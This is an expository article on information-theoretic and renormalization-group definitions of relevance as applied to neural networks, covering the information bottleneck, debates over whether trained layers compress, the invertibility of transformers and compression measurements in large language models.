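# Definitions of relevance from information theory and the renormalization group, applied to neural networks

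## Background: information, coarse-graining and the question of what to keep

A definition of relevance is a rule for deciding which details of a complicated system a shorter description has to keep. Several such definitions come from information theory, the mathematics of sending and storing messages. Others come from statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its particles. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied these definitions to neural networks, the learned programs behind current AI systems.

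Researchers need such a rule for networks because networks are so large. A network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and the largest language models have trillions of them. Training sets their values through many small corrections. No engineer chose what any single number is for, so the finished network comes without a list of parts and their purposes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long pursued a full account of networks' mechanisms, and that over the past year it has turned more towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. An account that is less than full has to leave something out, so it requires a choice about what to keep.

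### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, which change with every input even though the weights stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each word or word fragment has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that list and adds its result back in. These lists carry a great deal of information about the computation, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the raw numbers are opaque to a human reader.

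Researchers therefore look for features, which are variables computed from a network's internals and proposed as units of explanation. A feature might be a direction in activation space along which activations are large when the text is about ships. The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual hidden units in a layer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons long looked too complex to study directly, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and that much of the field turned to learned features instead. These are commonly found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

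Whether that detour was necessary is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main function, often with small related offshoots. If that is right, neurons are the right units to use, but a model still has far too many of them for anyone to read even a one-line description of each.

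Picking among the lines, or merging them, is a form of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, according to a stated rule. Physicists coarse-grain a magnet when they group its atomic magnets, or spins, into small blocks and record one number per block, such as the majority direction. Neural network researchers do something similar when they prune or cluster neurons, or keep only the few strongest patterns in a set of activations. Each rule discards some information, and comparing rules requires a measure of how much.

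### Four quantities from information theory

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A choice between two equally likely alternatives carries one bit. N such choices have 2^N possible outcomes and carry N bits, so a teletype with 32 symbols needs five bits per symbol.

Outcomes are rarely all equally likely, and the general measure allows for that. The entropy of a variable X is

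H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. It is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs to report the value of X, when the code can spread its cost over many reports. One of Shannon's example sources picks among five letters with equal probability, which works out at 2.32 bits per letter. Another picks among the same letters with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Its entropy is lower, 2.12 bits, because a code can give the common letter a short symbol, as telegraphers did when they gave E a single dot.

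Entropy concerns one variable. Relevance concerns two, and for that the basic quantity is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. It is zero only if X and Y are statistically independent, so it detects any kind of dependence, whereas an ordinary correlation coefficient measures only linear dependence.

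The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, p and q, over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from p with a code built for q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the usual sense, because swapping p and q can change its value. For example, encoding the tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time with a code built for a fair coin takes an average of 0.531 extra bits per toss, while encoding a fair coin's tosses with a code built for the 90% coin takes 0.737. If q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p, the divergence is infinite.

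Mutual information is a divergence, and *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses it in this form. I(X;Y) equals the divergence between the joint distribution p(x,y) and the product p(x)p(y), which would be the joint distribution if X and Y were independent. It is also the average over X of the divergence between p(y|x), the prediction of Y once x is known, and p(y), the prediction before x is known. A detail of X that never changes the prediction of Y therefore contributes nothing to I(X;Y).

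The remaining piece is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Suppose someone computes Z from X, perhaps with some added randomness, and has no other access to Y. Then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof starts from the fact that the information X and Z jointly give about Y can be added up in either order: I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). The term I(Z;Y|X) is zero because Z is computed from X and so adds nothing about Y once X is known. The shortfall, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), therefore equals I(X;Y|Z), the information about Y that X adds once Z is known, which cannot be negative.

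*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, uses the data processing inequality to explain why learned representations face a trade-off. A compressed representation cannot carry more information about the target than the original signal did, and compressing it further eventually loses some of that information. The inequality also applies across the layers of a network. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so the full set of activations can lose information about, say, the correct label of an image, but cannot gain any. The inequality limits only the amount of information. A later layer can make information far easier to extract without adding any, and a reversible scrambling of the activations leaves their mutual information with any other variable unchanged.

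### Two bits and a question

For example, let X consist of two independent fair bits, and let Y be a copy of the first bit, flipped with probability 10%.

X has 2 bits of entropy. Without knowing X, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once X is known, the only uncertainty left about Y is whether the flip happened, which has entropy −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits. So I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This matches the biased coin above because knowing the first bit of X raises the chance of guessing Y correctly from 50% to 90%. The first bit carries all 0.531 bits, and knowing only the second leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1.

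Suppose we compress X by keeping the first bit and dropping the second. The description is half as long and still carries 0.531 bits of information about Y, so the data processing inequality holds with equality. But if we want to know the second bit instead of Y, we can read it from the full X, and the compressed description gives no information about it. The table includes two other one-bit descriptions for comparison.

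| Description kept | Entropy in bits | Bits about Y | Bits about the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 | 0.531 | 1 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the two bits agree | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three shortened descriptions are equally long but have almost nothing else in common, so their quality can't be judged by length alone. The last row shows why scoring variables one at a time can mislead. Knowing only whether the bits agree doesn't help predict either one, but knowing this and the first bit determines the second.

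### Relevant to what, over which distribution, at what resolution

The formulas do not specify what Y should be, and Shannon explicitly set the meaning of messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". For anyone who wants a summary, though, choosing Y is most of the problem. Tishby and colleagues give the example of speech. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave, yet it keeps every word. It is an excellent compression for speech recognition but a poor one for identifying the speaker, because it discards the voice. Y is the words in the first case and the speaker's identity in the second, and it determines which features of the sound matter. Y is called the relevance variable, and the compressed description has to stay informative about it.

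How much relevant information a compression loses depends on the probabilities of the inputs as well as on the question. In the two-bit example the bits were independent, so dropping the second lost all the information about it. If the second bit instead agrees with the first 95% of the time, the same compression loses only 0.286 of the 1 bit of information about the second, because the first is a good guide to it. If the two always agree, it loses nothing.

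Measurements on real networks depend on the inputs in the same way. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a result from the AI company Goodfire on mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text through only some of their components. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the models' loss, their average prediction error, by only 2.9%. This suggests that most activations matter little most of the time, but the figure is an average over a particular body of text. The same pruning could give a different figure on text with a different mix of subjects, and the average does not show how the added error is distributed across the text.

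Resolution is the least obvious of the choices. If a number is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 and recorded to k binary digits, the record has k bits of entropy. This entropy grows without limit as k increases, so "all the information in the number" is not a finite amount. The first digit is enough to tell whether the number exceeds one half, but every further digit matters if the question is its exact position.

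Features also become more specific as a model grows. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version has a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. The same happens in sparse autoencoders as their dictionaries grow. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a coarse "scientist" feature that splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The coarse and fine features suit different questions, so it would be odd to call either set wrong.

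Greenspan and colleagues conclude that "relevance is not an absolute notion", and they turn this into a specification for any coarse-graining of a network. The user must supply a set of features, a notion of scale with a cutoff between fine and coarse, and one or more observables (measurable behaviours that the coarse description must preserve), each with an error tolerance. The procedure should then produce a smaller set of features, an ordering of them by relevance, and a bound on how much the discarded features can change the observables. The two-bit example meets the specification trivially, with Y as the observable and a tolerance of zero. For a trained network, each of these inputs and outputs is a research problem, especially the bound.

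### Five definitions

Researchers have used five exact definitions of relevance to study neural networks. The definitions come from different fields and decades, and they differ most basically in what they measure relevance against.

- Information about an output. Tishby and colleagues count a detail of a signal as relevant if it carries information about a chosen second variable, and they look for the compression that best trades brevity against that information.
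- Information about distant variables. In a large system such as a magnet, the part of a small region worth keeping is the part that carries information about what lies far away, an idea that the physicists Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel turned into a method in 2018.
- Growth under renormalization. Kenneth Wilson's renormalization group, from the early 1970s, repeats a coarse-graining and a change of scale many times over, and the relevant terms of a theory are those whose strength grows along the way.
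- Distinguishability of parameter values. A parameter matters to the extent that changing it changes the model's predicted distribution, which the statistician Ronald Fisher gave a measure for in the 1920s; Greenspan and colleagues describe recent work that uses it to discard, step by step, the parameter directions that data cannot resolve.
- A saving in description length. Under the principle that Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978, a detail belongs in a model if including it shortens the whole message, counting both the bits that state the model and the bits that state the data with the model's help.

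## Relevance as information about an output

Tishby and colleagues named their trade-off between brevity and relevant information the information bottleneck. For a signal X, a relevance variable Y and a compressed description Z, the problem is to

minimize I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

The user supplies the joint distribution p(x,y) and a number β. The solution is an encoder p(z|x), which gives the probability of each description z for each input x. The description depends on Y only through X.

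The first term measures how much information the description Z keeps about X, and the second measures how much it carries about Y, weighted by β. A further bit about X is worth keeping only if it adds at least 1/β bits about Y. At β = 0 every input gets the same description. This remains the best choice for any β below 1, because Z can't carry more information about Y than it does about X. As β grows further, the description becomes more detailed. Solving the problem for every β traces out the information curve, which shows the largest possible I(Z;Y) for each value of I(X;Z). Its slope at each point is 1/β.

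In rate distortion theory, the older account of lossy compression, the user must choose a distortion function, which scores how bad it is to replace x by z. Tishby and colleagues object that choosing this function already amounts to choosing the features. In the bottleneck, the user chooses Y instead, and the distortion function follows from that choice.

### Finding the encoder

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives three equations that the best encoder must satisfy:

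p(z|x) = p(z) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))) / N(x)

p(z) = Σ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|z)

Both sums run over x, and N(x) normalizes the probabilities. In the first equation, an input x is likely to get the description z if x and z lead to similar predictions of Y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions replaces the distortion function, and β sets how much a mismatch matters. Two inputs that lead to the same prediction have the same probability of getting each description, so a detail that never affects the prediction of Y doesn't affect the description either.

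Each distribution in the equations depends on the others, so Tishby and colleagues start from a guess and update the three distributions in turn. No update raises the quantity that the algorithm minimizes, and this quantity can't fall below zero, so the procedure converges.

In the earlier two-bit example, where Y copies the first bit of X with 10% errors, the second bit drops out at once. Let Z be a single bit, and let m be its correlation with the first bit of X. When m is small, each round of updates multiplies it by about 0.64β. At β = 1.2 that factor is 0.77, so repeated rounds shrink m towards zero. At β = 2 the factor is 1.28, and m grows until it levels off at about 0.89, where Z differs from the first bit roughly 5% of the time. Z then carries 0.70 bits about X and 0.41 of the available 0.531 bits about Y. The switch from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56, where 0.64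 is the square of 0.8, the correlation between the first bit and Y.

In larger problems the procedure can converge to the wrong answer, since different starting guesses can lead to different solutions. There is probably no general way to avoid this. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves that computing the best achievable value is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every p(x,y) unless P = NP. The proof encodes the problem of finding a large group of mutually connected nodes in a graph as a bottleneck problem. Approximation is also hard if the permitted error shrinks slightly faster than one over the number of possible inputs. When the inputs are images, that number is so large that the permitted error is tiny, so the theorem leaves room for rough approximations. It also leaves room for exact solutions when p(x,y) has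 a special form.

The number of values Z may need is another obstacle. The standard bound is one more than the number of possible inputs, which is too large to be useful for images. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (Hirche and Winter, 2026) gives a bound that depends on the number of labels instead, by first merging inputs whose predictions of Y differ by less than a tolerance ε. For k labels, at most (2/ε)^k groups remain. With ten labels and ε = 0.01, that is about 10^23, so the worst-case bound has little practical use. If every input has exactly one label, as in the MNIST set of handwritten digits, ten groups are enough and the merging introduces no error.

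### Features enter one at a time

*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solved the problem exactly for jointly Gaussian X and Y with any number of dimensions. The best encoder is then a linear projection of X plus Gaussian noise. The directions of the projection come from canonical correlation analysis, a standard method that splits X and Y into matched pairs of components. Each component of X correlates only with its partner in Y, with some strength ρ.

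A component enters the description at β = 1/ρ². The first small amount of information about it brings ρ² times as much information about Y, and this covers the cost only if ρ² exceeds 1/β. Past the threshold, each component that has entered contributes

½ log₂[(β − 1)ρ²/(1 − ρ²)] bits to I(X;Z),

and the same amount minus ½ log₂(βρ²) bits to I(Z;Y).

Suppose X has two components, whose correlations with Y are 0.9 and 0.3. Their thresholds are 1.23 and 11.1. The first component contains 1.20 bits of information about Y, and the second contains 0.07.

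| β | Components kept | Bits about X | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | First | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 5 | First | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| 20 | Both | 3.62 | 1.19 |
| 100 | Both | 6.01 | 1.25 |

At β = 5 the encoder keeps only the first component and captures 1.04 of its 1.20 bits. At β = 100 it keeps almost four more bits about X and about a fifth of a bit more about Y.

So β controls both which components the encoder keeps and how precisely it records them. If the first component has unit variance, the encoder at β = 5 multiplies it by about 4 before adding noise of unit variance. This multiplier is zero at the threshold and grows smoothly as β increases, so the encoder records a new component imprecisely at first. A component's variance does not affect its rank. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, would put a large fluctuation unrelated to Y first,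 whereas the bottleneck never keeps it.

Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, extended the threshold rule beyond Gaussian variables. They replace ρ with the strongest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y, after accounting for what Z already carries. The next transition comes when β reaches one over the square of this correlation. They also trained separate networks at many values of β on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the labels corrupted. Accuracy rose in jumps as β increased, and their method predicted the most prominent ones. On MNIST, it predicted when the networks would begin to distinguish new classes. The features that enter are distinctions between classes, and their order of entry ranks them by relevance.

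### Layers as successive encoders

A network trained to predict labels also turns X into a description that is informative about Y. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed treating each hidden layer as such a description, Z. The layers form a chain of encoders, which can lose information about X and Y but not gain any. Each layer can be plotted on a plane with axes I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), and its distance from the information curve measures how much irrelevant detail it still carries.

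Tishby and Zaslavsky also suggested that compression helps a network generalize, because the error in estimating I(Z;Y) from a finite sample grows with the number of values that Z effectively takes, which is about 2^I(X;Z). They conjectured that the best positions for layers should lie just past the transitions, the values of β at which the bottleneck solution changes form. A single neuron of the kind they consider can compute the right class probabilities only if its inputs are close to independent within each class, and they argue that this condition fails at those same values of β. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't test whether trained layers move towards the curve.

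Even in theory, a chain of encoders that are each optimal need not be optimal as a whole. It is in the Gaussian case, as Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, showed. If one optimal encoder with parameter β₁ feeds another with β₂, the pair is equivalent to a single optimal encoder with

β = β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂ − 1).

Two steps at β = 5 are equivalent to one step at β = 2.78. Each step coarsens the description, and the final description still lies on the curve. Kline and Palmer leave open whether other bottleneck problems have this property.

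In a transformer, a complete layer in this chain consists of the residual streams of all the words at a given depth, because later layers read from the streams of many words. The chain is harder to justify if Z is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, because the model can still read the prompt while it answers. *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) therefore replaces I(Z;Y) with I(Z;Y|X), the information that the reasoning adds about Y once the prompt is known. Its training method rewards correct answers and penalizes each word fragment according to how improbable it is under a separate language model. For one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, mild compression of this kind shortened the reasoning by about 24% and raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points.

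### A loss that a network can minimize

The iterative algorithm needs a table of p(x,y), which nobody has for images or text. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both information terms with bounds that a computer can estimate from examples. One network serves as the encoder and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, from which the program draws z. A second network, the decoder q(y|z), guesses the label from z. The training loss, averaged over examples (x,y), is

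−log q(y|z) + (1/β) D(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

The first term is the usual prediction error. It stands in for I(Z;Y) because an imperfect decoder can only lead to an underestimate of how much information z carries about the label. In the second term, r(z) is a fixed reference distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. The average divergence from r is at least I(X;Z), so reducing it limits how much information z can carry about the input. The program computes z as the encoder's mean plus scaled random noise, which makes the loss differentiable and allows ordinary gradient training. Alemi and colleagues attach their trade-off parameter to the compression term, as many later papers do, so it corresponds to 1/β here.

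On MNIST, their network misclassified 1.13% of test images at β = 1000, a small improvement over the 1.38% for a similar network without the bottleneck. The best results came when the bound on I(X;Z) was between 10 and 100 bits, although identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. The encoder that generalized best was therefore probably far from the most compressed one that could identify the digits.

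*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Such models tend to leak, meaning that the concept values carry information about the image beyond what their names suggest. To reduce this, the paper adds a penalty on the information between the image and the concept layer. On a dataset of bird photographs, the penalty raised class accuracy for every type of model tested, for example from 75.9% to 77.8%. The results on animal photographs were mixed, and one model fell from 83.6% to 82.3%. The paper also reports less leakage, which matters more for interpretability than a point or two of accuracy, since a concept that leaks isn't a faithful explanation of the prediction.

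### When the input determines the output

In many classification problems, each input X has exactly one correct label Y, so Y = f(X). *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the bottleneck then has three problems. The label is also a function of the input within any training set where no input occurs twice, however noisy the labelling was.

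The first problem is that β does not rank the distinctions between labels when Y = f(X). Each bit Z keeps about the label gives exactly one bit about Y, until Z contains the whole label. The information curve is therefore a straight line of slope 1 until Z's information about X and its information about Y both equal H(Y), and it is flat from there on. For any β below 1 the best Z is a constant, and for any finite β above 1 it is a copy of the label. All the intermediate descriptions tie at β = 1. In terms of the transition rule, every distinction between labels has a correlation of 1 with the output, so they all enter together.

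The second problem is that a point on the curve may correspond to a useless description. With ten equally common labels, a description that sorts them into two groups of five carries one bit about the input and one bit about the label. A description that copies the label about 30% of the time and is otherwise blank carries the same amounts. The objective also scores all 126 ways of forming the two groups equally. In Kolchinsky and colleagues' example of photographs of border collies, golden retrievers and teapots, we would expect a good compression to merge the two dogs first, but the objective does not reward this.

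The third is that if a network classifies every training example correctly, its last hidden layer must contain all the information about the label, and so must every layer before it. The layers can differ in how much information they retain about X, but none can compress X further by giving up information about the label.

Kolchinsky and colleagues repair the first problem by squaring the cost:

minimize I(X;Z)² − βI(Z;Y).

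With the squared penalty, each further bit about X is penalized more than the last, so every value of β picks out one point on the curve. On the straight part of the curve, I(X;Z) equals β/2 bits, up to the maximum of H(Y). In tests on MNIST with a noisy two-unit hidden layer, the original objective gave only three kinds of solution: no compression, one cluster per digit, and a single cluster for everything. The squared penalty gave ten clusters, then six, three and one as the pressure to compress increased. One three-cluster solution gave the digits 1 and 7 their own clusters and put the other eight together, but further runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. Squaring the penalty thus restores β's control over the amount of compression but leaves the choice of groups arbitrary.

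The MNIST experiments also give reason not to read much into the value of β in a trained model. In theory, the description should collapse at β = 1. In the test by Kolchinsky and colleagues, it collapsed at about 2.2, which they attributed to practical details of the optimization. In the main experiment by Alemi and colleagues, errors rose sharply once β fell below about 100, perhaps because their bound on I(X;Z) is loose.

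Anyone simplifying a trained network can also avoid these difficulties by taking the network's own output as Y instead of the correct label. A typical classifier or language model gives every possible output some probability, and Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a proof that the information curve then has no straight stretches. This suits language models best, because several next words are often plausible. If a classifier is almost always certain, the difficulties remain in approximate form, and nearly every value of β gives almost the same description.

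## Whether trained layers discard what the output does not need

If trained layers lie near the information curve, as Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed, they must have discarded most of the detail about the input that doesn't help to predict the label. Researchers have been testing this prediction since 2017, and their results seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured I(X;Z), the information that a layer's activations Z carry about the input X.

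### Fitting, then compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, ran the first test on a very small network. The input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns, and the task was to predict a binary label. The hidden layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. With so few patterns, they could count how often each combination of bins occurred with each input and label.

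Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network from 50 random starting points and tracked every layer in the information plane. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input. When the training set contained 85% of the patterns, information about the label mostly kept rising during this second phase. When it contained only 5%, the layers lost information about the label too. The trained layers ended up very close to the information curve.

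Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to randomness in training. Each correction to the weights is computed from a small random sample of examples, so the corrections vary around an average direction. After about 350 epochs, this variation was larger than the average correction. They argued that the weights then wander among settings that fit the training data equally well, and that this wandering erases unneeded detail about the input. They also suggested that compression is largely why deep networks generalize. On MNIST they measured only the variation in the corrections, not information, so their direct evidence for compression comes from small artificial tasks.

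### The resolution of the estimate

The exact value of I(X;Z) could not have fallen in these networks. They have no internal randomness, so their activations are a fixed function of the input. If the input is continuous, I(X;Z) is generally infinite, because every further digit of an activation reveals more about the input. If the input has a finite number of possible values and no two of them produce the same activations, then Z identifies X, and I(X;Z) equals H(X) whatever the weights are. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that in tanh networks different inputs produce different activations for all but a vanishingly small set of weights, even when later layers have fewer neurons. In the 2017 experiment, H(X) is 12 bits, and the reported fall came from the width of the bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the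 measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached a constant 12 bits.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, which first appeared in 2018, used a single neuron to explain how bins produce a fall. The input X is a standard Gaussian variable, the neuron computes tanh(wX), and 30 bins record the result. Their formula gives these values for four settings of the weight w:

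| Weight w | Information about X after binning, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

When the weight is small, all the activations fall into a few bins near zero. At w = 1 they spread over all 30 bins. When the weight is large, nearly all of them fall into the two end bins, so the bin determines little more than the sign of X. If a network starts with small weights and ends with large ones, the information the bin gives about X will therefore rise and then fall. The exact activation determines X at all of these weights, because tanh has an inverse.

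Most modern networks use activation functions that do not level off on both sides, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In the one-neuron model with ReLU, the binned information keeps growing as the weight grows. Saxe and colleagues then trained the 2017 network with ReLU in place of tanh, using 100 bins to cover the range of activations, and the layers' information about the input rose throughout training. They also found that tanh layers compressed but ReLU layers did not in larger networks trained on MNIST. For these networks, they used an estimator that places a small Gaussian cloud around each activation instead of using bins.

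Saxe and colleagues' other experiments are evidence against both the proposed cause of compression and its proposed benefit. When they computed each correction from the whole training set, which removes the randomness, tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Compression also did not track generalization. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but overfitted, and linear networks never compressed, whether they generalized well or badly. A poor estimator can't explain the lack of compression in the linear networks, because Saxe and colleagues calculated the information there exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise.

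Saxe and colleagues found support for a weaker version of the original idea. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the output and 70 that did not. The layer's total information about the input, I(X;Z), grew during training, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs fell after an initial rise. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the data, not in a separate phase. A layer can therefore suppress irrelevant detail while I(X;Z) rises, and a plot of I(X;Z) alone will not show it.

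Bins and assumed noise are part of the experimenter's measurement and don't affect what the network computes. Goldfeld and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron while the network was training and running. This makes I(X;Z) finite, and *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that its value then depends on the representations the network has learned. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected their MNIST network, which made 51 errors on the validation images, compared with 50 without noise. It made 86 errors at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. However, estimating I(X;Z) takes a lot of computation because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one of their small examples, the theoretical requirement was 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more made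 no difference.

In these noisy networks, information about the input fell in some cases and not in others, depending on how tightly the activations clustered. In Goldfeld and colleagues' simplest example, one neuron receives −3, −1, 1 or 3, and only 3 has a different label. If the four activations are far apart compared with the noise, the output identifies the input and carries 2 bits. If training pushes the first three together until the noise blurs them, the output identifies only the input's group and carries 0.81 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks without noise also cluster their activations by class, and that the binned estimates had been measuring this clustering. Training does produce the clusters, but in a network without noise the differences within a cluster remain, and a later layer could magnify them again.

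Results since then have remained mixed, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* concludes. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, even when they used tanh. Kristoffer Wickstrøm and colleagues, using a different estimator, reported both fitting and compression in VGG16, a well-known convolutional network. Results can differ between estimators because each has its own threshold for how close two activations must be to count as the same.

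### Networks that keep the whole input

A network can generalize well even if its hidden layers keep all the information in the input. In 2018 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Arnold Smeulders and Edouard Oyallon built the i-RevNet, in which each layer has an exact inverse, so the image can be reconstructed from the activations at any depth before the final step, which produces the class scores. The i-RevNet classified the photographs in ImageNet, a standard large dataset, about as accurately as a comparable ordinary network.

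Language models keep everything in the prompt without being specially designed to. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token (word or word fragment), from which the model predicts the next one. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and prompt length, smooth activation functions, random initial weights and ordinary gradient training.

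The proof takes a pair of different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the weights. Every component of the transformer is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final activations. A training step can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so this probability stays zero after training. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result extends from one pair to all pairs of such prompts.

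The theorem doesn't give the distance between different prompts' activations, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured it. They compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a collision when two activations were less than one millionth apart. They found no collisions in any layer of six language models. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at all its positions in one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activations. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

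This result has two limits. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible only for inputs made of real tokens, not for arbitrary numerical inputs. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. The last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B are 4,096 numbers, which hold at most 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes up to 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, some prompts must therefore share the same activations, although ordinary text is predictable enough that this may never happen in practice.

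I(X;Z) therefore equals H(X) at every layer of such a model, before and after training. The bottleneck's compression term is then constant and can't be used to rank layers.

### Compression in large language models

Measurements at limited resolution can still reveal differences between layers and between models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) made such measurements on the 1, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo2, a family of open language models whose developers publish snapshots from throughout training. Binning every neuron would take far too much memory in models of this size, so they used what they call a soft-entropy estimator.

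1. Scale each activation vector to length one, so that only its direction counts.
2. Compare it with 100 randomly chosen reference directions, and turn the similarities into 100 probabilities that add up to one.
3. Average these probabilities over all tokens in the sample, and compute the entropy of the result as a fraction of its maximum, log₂ 100.
4. Do the same separately for the tokens that share each value of X, and take the weighted average of those entropies.
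5. Subtract the second entropy from the first to get I(X;Z), and average over layers.

X should be all the text up to the current token, but most long passages occur only once, which leaves nothing to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore replace the full context with the last one to four tokens, a simplification called n-gram back-off. Y is the same number of tokens immediately after X. They sampled 10,000 passages from C4, a large crawl of web pages.

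They could not compute the information curve for models with such large vocabularies, so they used the straight line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) instead, which follows from the data processing inequality. They call the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) a model's optimality, and it equals 1 on the line.

The 7B and 32B models went through two phases. In the first, their activations gained information about both the preceding and the following tokens. In the second, as the prediction error began to level off, the models slowly lost information about the preceding tokens and moved towards the line. With one-token contexts, they kept their information about the next token during this second phase, but with three or four tokens they lost information about both. The 1B model went through the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line. Other model families also varied. Pythia 6.9B, which was trained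 on far less text, was still in the first phase late in its training.

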